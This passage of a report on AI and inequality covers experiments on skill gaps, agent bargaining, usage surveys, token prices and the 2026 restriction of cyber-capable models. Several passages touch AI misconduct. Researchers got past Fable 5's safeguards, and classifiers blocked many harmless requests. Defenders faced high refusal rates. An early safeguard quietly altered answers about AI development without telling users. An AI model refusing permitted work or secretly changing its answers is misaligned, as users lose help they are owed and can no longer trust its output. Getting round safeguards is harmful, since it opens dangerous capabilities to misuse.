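Their model could explain why so many experiments have found that AI narrows gaps. Of the ten they list, seven found narrowing and three widening. Many of the tools in these studies were better than the weakest workers but worse than the best. People who are good at one mental task also tend to be good at others. Among 1,618 Americans in a national survey, maths and verbal SAT scores had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation examined. When skills are correlated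 in this way, the model predicts that AI narrows the gap now and may widen it once AI surpasses the best workers.

The pattern may be different inside a single company that hires people of similar overall ability. It may employ one analyst who scores 5 for writing and 3 for presenting, and another who scores 3 for writing and 5 for presenting. Among its staff, the better writers are the worse presenters, even if the two skills go together in the wider population. The same tool could therefore have opposite effects in an experiment inside one firm and in one that recruits from the general public.

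The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that workers use AI exactly when it is better than they are. Merali's professionals often didn't. If the weaker analyst in the example keeps submitting a report worth 3 while the stronger one submits the AI's report worth 6, the gap in report scores grows from 2 to 3 instead of vanishing as the theory predicts. Riedl and Weidmann's users did better than the assumption allows, performing better with GPT-4o than either they or the model did alone. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that skill in using AI could act as another task, and that their predictions would be less clear if the people who have that skill tend to lack others.

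Testing the predicted reversal would require following one job as AI goes from worse than most people who do it to better than nearly all of them. Merali's second experiment covers roughly that range, since grades for the models' own work ran from about the human average to far above it. Comparing weak and strong participants in that data would test the prediction directly.

### Agents that do the whole job

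In Merali's second experiment, people could only chat with their model. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34, which was indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that also involved steps such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet. Agents that can use such software themselves remove this limit and may leave the user with little to do. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the best-known experiments mostly measure AI helping workers and are less informative about AI replacing them.

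If two people hand over the whole job to AI agents, the gap between their results depends only on the quality of the agents. If one person's agent produces work worth 30 and the other's produces work worth 20, the gap is 10 no matter which person is more skilled.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then found trading partners and negotiated prices without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

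People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the chance of a sale. It also had no significant effect on the price, after accounting for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions.

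People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The pilot involved volunteers at an AI company with little money at stake, and interviews of less than ten minutes left little room for users' skill to matter. Still, it is a clear example of a gap that comes from the tool rather than the person using it.

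Bargaining also differs from writing reports because one side's gain is the other's loss. Even with better AI, a buyer and a seller can't both get a better price for the same bike. If everyone has a stronger agent, they may end up where they started, but if only some people do, they can gain at the others' expense. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) identifies the shift from contests between people to contests between their agents as a new source of inequality.

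*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence from several studies that when AI agents negotiate with each other, the weaker one tends to lose. It discusses two proposed remedies, a basic level of agent service for everyone and a credential that would let people limit their agent to dealing with agents of similar ability, but says neither is likely to be easy. It also argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. An agent that compares offers across many sites could be valuable to someone who has no time to do it, even if a richer person's agent does it better.

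## Who uses AI tools, who pays for them and who reports gains

Outside experiments, people have to find an AI tool for themselves, decide that it's worth their time and perhaps pay for it.

Basic access to AI tools is already very wide. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). In October, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Both services have free versions. But these totals count someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who works with AI all day, so they are a poor guide to who benefits much from it.

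### Income and education in the United States

The most detailed American figures come from a survey that the Census Bureau ran in June 2025. The Bureau calls the survey experimental and puts the sample at about 30,000 households (U.S. Census Bureau, *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives a similar figure, 40.2%, for the lower-income group.

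The wording of the question matters more, because the Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI, and richer households often have more adults. If every adult independently had a 40% chance of using AI, 40% of people living alone would answer yes, compared with 64% of people in two-adult households. Richer households are also more likely to include someone with a job, and employed people reported more AI use than unemployed people (66.7% against 44.1%).

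These differences probably explain only part of the gap, because it also appears when researchers ask people about themselves. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

The Census survey also included a question for people who reported using AI about whether it had made them more productive. Multiplying the share of each group that reported using AI by the share of those users who reported a gain gives the share of the whole group that reported both.

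| Group | Reported AI use | Users who felt more productive | Whole group reporting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $150,000 or more | 77% | 53% | 41% |
| Income under $25,000 | 42% | 30% | 13% |
| Bachelor's degree | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| High school diploma only | 46% | 31% | 14% |

The richest group was 1.8 times as likely as the poorest to report using AI, but about 3.2 times as likely to report both using it and gaining from it, because its users were also more likely to report gains. However, people may feel more productive without getting more done, and a question about productivity may mean little to someone who is retired or out of work.

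Income seems to matter mainly for whether people use AI at all. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* analysed 7,209 adults from the same survey and found that education and income strongly predicted who used AI. Among users, education and age predicted how many different things they used it for, while income added little.

The gap at work is also mostly in whether people use AI at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Among workers who had used AI in their jobs for any purpose, the shares who had done so in the past week were much closer, at 75% and 59%. The jobs themselves must explain part of the gap, since a roofer has fewer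 documents to summarise than a paralegal.

Most of the time savings that workers reported were modest. Of those who had used AI at work in the past week, 56% thought it had saved them two hours or less, and 30% thought it had saved them three or more. Another 13% said it had saved them no time or made their work take longer.

### Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users

More encouragingly, Bailey reports that in a survey of 81,000 people who use Anthropic's Claude, those at both ends of the wage scale reported the largest productivity gains. High earners were the most enthusiastic, while low-wage workers often gained because AI let them take on tasks they couldn't do before. The low-wage workers' gains fit the experiments in which weaker performers gained most.

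People who get nothing from a tool tend to stop using it, so a survey of current users misses them. Suppose 100 low-paid and 100 high-paid workers hear about a chatbot. Of the low-paid workers, 20 try it and 10 find it useful enough to keep using. Of the high-paid workers, 70 try it and 50 keep using it. A survey of current users would show that all respondents in both groups had gained, although the chatbot benefited 10% of the low-paid workers and 50% of the high-paid workers.

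Claude's users are also far from typical. The research group Epoch AI pooled three American polls from March and April 2026 and found that 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 50% of all adults. Only 2.5% lived in households earning under $25,000. The sample included only 201 Claude users, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance. A low-wage worker who uses Claude may well have a high-earning partner or parent, or an unusual interest in technology.

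Anthropic's survey is therefore good evidence that low-wage workers can gain a lot, but it doesn't reliably show how many do. The Census Bureau also asked only users about productivity, but it found them by sampling all kinds of households, so they include people who tried AI once and weren't impressed. Its results deserve more weight when comparing income groups.

### Time saved at home

There is also evidence of benefit that doesn't rely on self-reports. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records of web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that spent more time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on websites whose content a chatbot could replace were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. Because adopters may have differed from other households in many ways, the researchers used only the variation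 in adoption predicted by this earlier browsing to estimate the effects of adoption.

Adopting ChatGPT increased the time households spent on leisure browsing but did not change the time they spent on productive tasks, such as studying or looking for a job. Households mostly used ChatGPT during productive tasks, so the researchers infer that households got more done in the same time. They estimate from a model that efficiency at these tasks rose by 76% to 176%.

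The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The estimate implies that leisure browsing rose by about 150 log points, to roughly 4.5 times its earlier level, which is hard to believe for a typical household. The conclusion about efficiency also depends on the model, because browsing records measure how long people spent on a task but not what they achieved. If the gains are anywhere near this large, though, it matters a good deal that richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster.

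### The gender gap and training

In the United States, women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots at all. Gottfried and colleagues report that men were 11 percentage points ahead in 2024, but by February 2026 the shares were 50% for men and 47% for women, too close to count as a difference. Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, but that would explain the narrower gap only if the new wording affected men and women differently.

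Men still use chatbots more often than women and are more likely to report benefits. In the same survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots daily, while 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity. The Census Bureau found a similar pattern in workplace use in March 2026. Among people who used AI in their jobs, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the past week, although roughly equal shares (29% and 32%) hadn't used it at all that week.

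In the older Census figures, from June 2025, 61.7% of men and 52.4% of women reported any AI use, a gap of about 9 points. This is odd because the question covered the whole household, so a man and a woman who live together should give the same answer. The gap must come from people who don't live with anyone of the other sex, or from couples in which one partner doesn't know whether the other uses AI.

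Use of AI at work has grown among both men and women, with no clear trend in the gap between them. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), professional use in April, August and November 2025 was 48%, 54% and 61% among men, and 34%, 46% and 49% among women. The gap narrowed from 14 points to 8, then widened to 12. Each survey covered only about a thousand adults, so the widening could easily be chance.

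Men also use AI more than women within the same industry. The EDU Ledger reported on a survey in which 82% of men and 40% of women working in health care used AI, with almost the same gap in finance. These gaps can't be due to men and women working in different industries, but they might be due to differences in their jobs. Surgeons and care assistants, for example, both work in hospitals but have different uses for a chatbot.

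Bailey argues that training closes the gap quickly. She cites Google research, reported by the Financial Times, in which one session tripled daily AI use among women in the UK. There is no matching figure for men, so this doesn't show that the gap narrowed. If 6% of women and 10% of men used AI daily and training tripled both shares, the gap would grow from 4 percentage points to 12. Training could still help women more, since they start with less confidence. In the Census data, 17% of women who used AI felt prepared to use it at work, compared with 27% of men. To find out, researchers would need to offer the same session to randomly chosen men and women and follow both groups for several months, ideally measuring their work as well as how often they used the tool.

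### Whether gaps by income, education and age are closing

Blank and colleagues found that the gaps in ChatGPT adoption by income and age were still widening at the end of 2024, though their data leave out phones and so may miss some poorer and younger users. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that between April and August 2025, AI use grew fastest among lower-income and less educated Americans. But NORC's later report shows that AI use at work peaked in August among people with a high school education or less, while it kept rising among people with at least some college education.

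Gottfried and colleagues found that people in their thirties and forties had almost caught up with those under 30 in their use of AI, at 61% against 66%. Use had also risen among people aged 65 and over, but it was still only 23%.

A widening gap in the early years is normal even for a technology that everyone ends up using. Suppose use in a richer group rises from 10% to 50%, 80% and then 90%, while use in a poorer group rises from 5% to 25%, 60% and 85%. The gap grows from 5 points to 25, then shrinks to 20 and 5. Someone who looked only at the first two dates would expect it to keep growing. The trend to 2024 is weak evidence of how large the income gap will eventually be.

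Catching up isn't guaranteed, however. About seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use them. Price was not among the five possible reasons Pew asked about, so these answers can't show how many people would use a better tool if it cost less.

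The gap may be moving from whether people use AI to how much they use it. In a poll of American and British workers that Bailey cites, more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. That ratio is almost four to one, whereas the ratio for any chatbot use in Pew's survey was 1.6 to one. Among all American adults, the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

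Changes within one survey are more trustworthy than differences between surveys, though. Pew found about a quarter of adults using chatbots daily in February, three times Edelman's figure for March. People probably report more use when asked about their habits than when asked how many days they used a chatbot.

### Use across countries

Gaps between countries are larger than most gaps within the United States, and recent evidence suggests they are growing. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to research by Liu and Wang cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026). The paper also cites Microsoft's finding that AI was spreading twice as quickly in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. Microsoft reported that the gap was still widening in the first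 quarter of 2026.

This is compatible with rapid growth in poorer countries, which Daepp and Slaughter also describe. If use rose from 20% to 24% in the North and from 10% to 12% in the South, it would be growing twice as fast in the North in percentage points. The gap would widen from 10 points to 12, but the North's rate would still be twice the South's.

Language is an obstacle to AI adoption, but income and internet access seem to explain more of the gap between countries. Countries whose languages are poorly represented in AI training data have adopted AI at a rate about 50% lower than other countries. After researchers accounted for wealth, population and internet access, adoption in these countries was still about 20% below the expected rate. Better models could reduce the part of the gap due to language.

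In their own study, Daepp and Slaughter looked at what people did with AI once they had it. They analyzed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with the free version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone with fewer than five conversations and sampled up to 250 people from each place, so small countries count as much as large ones. They then used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose.

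Schooling was the most common main purpose in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer ones (its correlation with national income per person was −0.64). Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (+0.69). Early internet use showed the opposite pattern. Disadvantaged people spent more of their time online on entertainment and less on things likely to help them get ahead.

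If users in poorer countries are learning more, AI could help them catch up. But Daepp and Slaughter offer two less hopeful explanations. Students may be the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poorer countries may be at an earlier stage of adoption. People in rich countries may also use subscription tools for paid work and the free chatbot for leisure. A conversation about homework doesn't show that anyone learned anything, since the chatbot may have done the homework.

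Users in Asia and Africa often wrote in English even where relatively few people speak it. Other languages were rare in the conversations unless models scored above about 65% in them on a standard knowledge test, and they averaged 41% in African languages. People may have switched to English because the chatbot was worse in their own language, or the first users may have been mostly educated people who were already comfortable in English. Models have become much better in many languages since 2024, so repeating the study would help separate the two explanations. If poor quality was the obstacle, use of the improved languages should have risen.

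### Free versions, subscriptions and tokens

People get AI in three main ways. Most chatbots have a free version that limits how much people can use it or which model they get. A subscription raises these limits for a fixed monthly fee. Software developers and companies usually pay by the token.

The free version of ChatGPT was a large step towards equal access. Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* describes a writer who cancelled a paid AI writing service soon after ChatGPT appeared, because ChatGPT was free and quickly became better. Income still affects who can afford a subscription. A hypothetical $20 a month would come to $240 a year, about 1% of a household income of $25,000 but 0.16% of an income of $150,000.

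Employers pay for only some of the AI that people use at work. In an April 2026 Ipsos poll, a third of people who used AI for work had a service their employer provided, while half relied entirely on free access or their own subscriptions. An employee whose company pays may have a better tool and permission to use it with company documents.

The choice of service also varies with income. About 24% of American adults live in households earning under $50,000. Epoch AI found that this group made up 6% of Claude's weekly users, 17% of ChatGPT's and 32% of those of Meta AI, which is built into Meta's social media apps. These services differ in much more than price, and a free assistant may be all that someone needs to translate a letter. But in Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent got worse deals without noticing, so AI users should not all be treated as having equal access.

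### Falling token prices

Tokens have become much cheaper. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that one index of the average price paid fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to under $1 in October. Another index, based on what businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from its February peak. In September, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the price firms paid had fallen 41% since March.

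These indexes track the average price buyers pay, not the price of a fixed level of quality, so they can fall when buyers switch to cheaper models even if no model's price changes. Suppose an expensive model costs $5 per million tokens and a cheap one costs $0.50. If buyers cut the expensive model's share of their tokens from 40% to 20%, the average price falls from $2.30 to $1.40, a drop of 39%. The indexes therefore give less support than they seem to for the argument, made by optimists about access, that the price of any given level of quality keeps falling and whatever only the rich can afford today will soon be cheap for everyone.

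Some of the recent fall came from this kind of switching, mostly towards open-weight models, and some came from agents reusing stored text, which companies charge less for. But OpenAI and Anthropic also cut their prices, and Steve Hou, head of research at the company behind the first index, told Phillips that each new generation of models had been more capable and cheaper. The switching is also partly good news for access, because it suggests that cheap models can now do work that used to need expensive ones. Prices for a fixed level of quality are therefore probably falling, but the 54% figure doesn't measure that fall.

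Total spending on AI can also rise while tokens get cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. With 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, total spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Phillips notes that, more recently, business spending was flat for two months while use kept growing, so the pattern may be changing.

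### The "token divide"

Tom Wheeler, a former American telecommunications regulator, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that lower prices alone won't close the growing divide in access to intelligence. He could be right, because if one person spends $10 a month on tokens and a company spends $10,000, halving the price doubles what each of them gets, and the company still has 1,000 times as much.

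Whether that matters depends on what they use it for. Someone who wants to understand a letter from the tax office needs a certain amount of help, and more tokens add little after that, so falling prices can close the gap for uses like this. In a dispute or a competition, how much help one side needs depends on how much the other side has. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the imaginary example of Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her, while she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after a while. Cheaper tokens would help her write a better reply, but the lawyer could also use them to write more letters.

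The essay proposes that the government pay for a minimum number of tokens for every American, which people could spend with competing providers. This would help people like Maria most with tasks that have a natural limit, such as understanding an eviction notice. It would do less to narrow the gap between how much AI she and a large company can use. Fortune mentions a company that had capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, 75 times the price of the hypothetical $20 subscription, and no public allowance is likely to match that.

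Critics also doubt that free access will stay this generous. An opinion article in Asia Times (2026) argues that ordinary users' quotas are shrinking while well-funded users are told to spend more. Caribou, which writes about digital inclusion, argues that cost affects how people use AI as well as whether they use it. Someone worried about reaching a limit may ask one question and accept the first answer, while someone with no limit can ask for several drafts, have them checked and try again.

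Some differences between users would remain even if tokens were free and unlimited. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) points out that the heaviest users have hundreds of hours of practice with systems that change every few weeks, as well as better tools and earlier access to them. Training can provide some of that practice, but AI companies decide who gets earlier access, and they now don't offer some of their strongest models to the public at any price.

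## When the strongest models are withheld from the public

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their strongest models from the public because the models had become very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but restricted it because a criminal could still misuse it. Greater capability therefore does not make AI safer in every sense, and each gain in this kind of capability gives developers another reason to limit who can use their models.

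### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, mostly large American technology companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

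Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Groups that protect open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain, received $4 million in donations. Some open-source foundations also took part and received credits. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help open-source projects with security.

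On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The expansion added industries such as power, water and health care, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme has reached about one in a thousand.

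### Fable 5 and the requests it hands over

A week later, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If so, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

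This greatly improved access. In April, Anthropic had withheld the whole model from the public, even for ordinary programming and office work. From June, it withheld help only on certain topics, so an accountant could use nearly everything the Glasswing partners could.

Most of the requests such a system blocks are likely to be harmless, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the classifiers catch 99% of them but also flag 4% of the harmless ones. The classifiers would block 99 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones, or roughly 400 harmless requests for each harmful one. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off so that it could release the model sooner.

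Withholding the strongest models mainly hurts people who work in the restricted fields. At launch, Fable 5 redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity should also expect it to redirect many of their requests. A hospital's security team may therefore have to protect patient records with a weaker model than the one it can use to write emails.

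VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* describes a safeguard that, at first, could change or weaken answers to some requests about AI development without clearly telling the user. Anthropic later apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Researchers at Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws, and the US government responded by imposing export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users three days after the launch. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

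Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government interrupted access to a useful general model for almost three weeks because of an ability that anyone could get by downloading another model. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary programming.

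### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI first restricted individual abilities according to who was asking. It introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who had proved their identity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that the company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favours objective criteria and automated checks.

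By May, the programme had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use it with fewer refusals for tasks such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix worked. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised tests that imitate an attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained this last version mainly to refuse less, and did not mean it to be much more capable than the ordinary one. So the public already had a model of about the same ability, though trusted users were allowed to use more of that ability.

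OpenAI became more restrictive once its models improved. In August, it delayed its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meanwhile facing high refusal rates from the leading models, and that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

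Anthropic, by contrast, widened access. Since October, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Independent researchers with a paid plan can apply for the lowest level, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. The two higher levels are only for organisations, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the highest. Six months after the first announcement, a lone researcher could get a newer Mythos model than the one Apple and Google had received in April, though with more safeguards.

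### Time for defenders

The case for withholding a model depends on defenders getting it before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. The argument works only if competitors need some time to catch up, defenders can fix enough flaws in that time, and the selected users keep the model from leaking.

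The software developer Simon Willison found the basic argument convincing. He had already suspected that the industry might need to invest heavily to prepare for a surge in discovered flaws. He also called the lack of a general release bad news for anyone who wasn't a trusted partner.

Hospitals and schools are obvious examples of organisations left out. Attackers often target them, and few of them can show that an attack would affect 100 million people. The best defence of leaving them out is that they can benefit from the model without having access to it. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation uses the model to fix a flaw in its software, every hospital that runs the software can install the fix. Giving the model to a few suppliers could therefore protect far more organisations than giving it to the same number of hospitals.

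But a hospital is protected only once it installs the fix, and a bank with a large security team can probably install it faster. Fixes from suppliers also don't help with weak passwords, badly configured networks or programs the hospital wrote itself. Even if every organisation became safer, the gap between well-staffed and badly staffed ones could grow.

Anthropic's second response was to share the model's results without giving access to the model itself. From August, customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes. They couldn't give the model other instructions, which made misuse much harder. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to build Mythos into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. This seems a good compromise for organisations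 that know what task they need done, although someone still has to pay for the product and act on what it finds.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that American operators would get this help first and other countries later.

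The replies are weaker for poorer countries. When Anthropic reviews an applicant, it considers the legal environment, whether someone could divert the model's abilities elsewhere, and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access. These are sensible security questions, but they could exclude a well-run hospital because of the country it is in. OpenAI offered access to Ukraine's government in September, and in November it described its work with NATO, which had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Both decisions make sense as defence policy, but neither does much for a clinic in Malawi. Anthropic's June group covered more than 15 countries, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't tell how many were in poor countries.

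### Companies as kingmakers

Another objection is that an AI company shouldn't choose which other companies get an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the original partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor with equally good engineers might still have been unable to offer customers the same results.

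The partners were supposed to use the model for defence, which should have limited their advantage in other kinds of work. Restricting a dangerous ability also requires somebody to choose who gets access, so the fair comparison is between ways of choosing. Published criteria and an application form are better than private lobbying, and both companies have moved towards them. It is hard to check whether the companies apply the criteria evenly, though, when the names of those accepted are secret.

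Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. So far, much of the outside involvement has come from the US government, which helps review applicants for the highest level of access. This makes the decision less purely commercial, but foreign applicants now depend on a government that isn't accountable to them and can change the rules quickly, as it did with June's export controls.

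### Open-weight models as a counterweight

People can use an open-weight model without applying for access. Once they have downloaded it, they can keep running it even if the developer or a government later objects, and they can train it to stop refusing requests. Open models are therefore useful to everyone the trusted-access programmes leave out, including the people those programmes are meant to stop.

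The best open models are not far behind the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer lag for cybersecurity.

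Raschka's comparison leaves out models that the public can't use, so withholding a model makes open ones look closer to the frontier than they are. Suppose a developer finishes a model in April and releases it in June, and an open model matches it in September. The gap is three months if counted from the release, but five months if counted from when the developer finished the model.

Two estimates suggest that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders months, rather than years, to prepare. If Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months applied, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview's hacking abilities between early October and early November 2026. Anthropic's forecast was slightly later. In June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

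American companies already use Chinese open models widely. The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Companies may also value their reliability, since the June order that cut off Fable 5 couldn't have disabled a model running on a company's own computers.

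The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. By Raschka's estimates, an electricity company that switched from the best Chinese open model to the best American one would fall back about three months in general capability. That may be acceptable if the security concerns are justified. A small utility could find the switch harder, especially if it chose the Chinese model because it couldn't afford anything else. The restrictions also wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the models.

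### Attacks with cheap models

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes how attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Resale is also a problem for trusted-access programmes, because checking a customer's identity helps only if that customer is using the model.

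The agency's description of the attacks doesn't fit the idea that open models were catching up with Mythos Preview, although the timing does. It found nothing novel about them. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers evidently didn't need the strongest model to do more damage. Keeping Mythos from the public couldn't prevent these attacks, though it may have prevented something worse.

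This is the clearest drawback of wide access, and it probably does the most harm to organisations that can't maintain basic security. Many of them are the same hospitals, schools and small businesses that had no early access to the best defensive tools. A cheap open model can help them too, but only if someone there has the time and skill to use it, while an attack needs only one person with that time and skill.

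### Whether the delay helped defenders

Organisations with their own engineers seem to have used the head start well. By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But finding a flaw protects people only once it is fixed, and Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed.

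More complete figures exist for open-source software. The first column below comes from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard preserved in a post to an Openwall (2026) mailing list, and the second comes from Anthropic's (2026) November update of the dashboard. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
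| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between the two dates, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Anthropic's models had flagged about 38,000 possible flaws in total, most of which no outside firm had reviewed.

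The backlog is slightly less serious than it looks. Some reports are false alarms, some describe flaws that maintainers reasonably choose not to fix, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Maintainers may also have dealt with the most dangerous flaws first. But a fix counts as soon as a maintainer releases it, even if no one has installed it. And according to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic removed many duplicate reports before the November count, so the number of separate reported flaws may have grown faster than the table shows.

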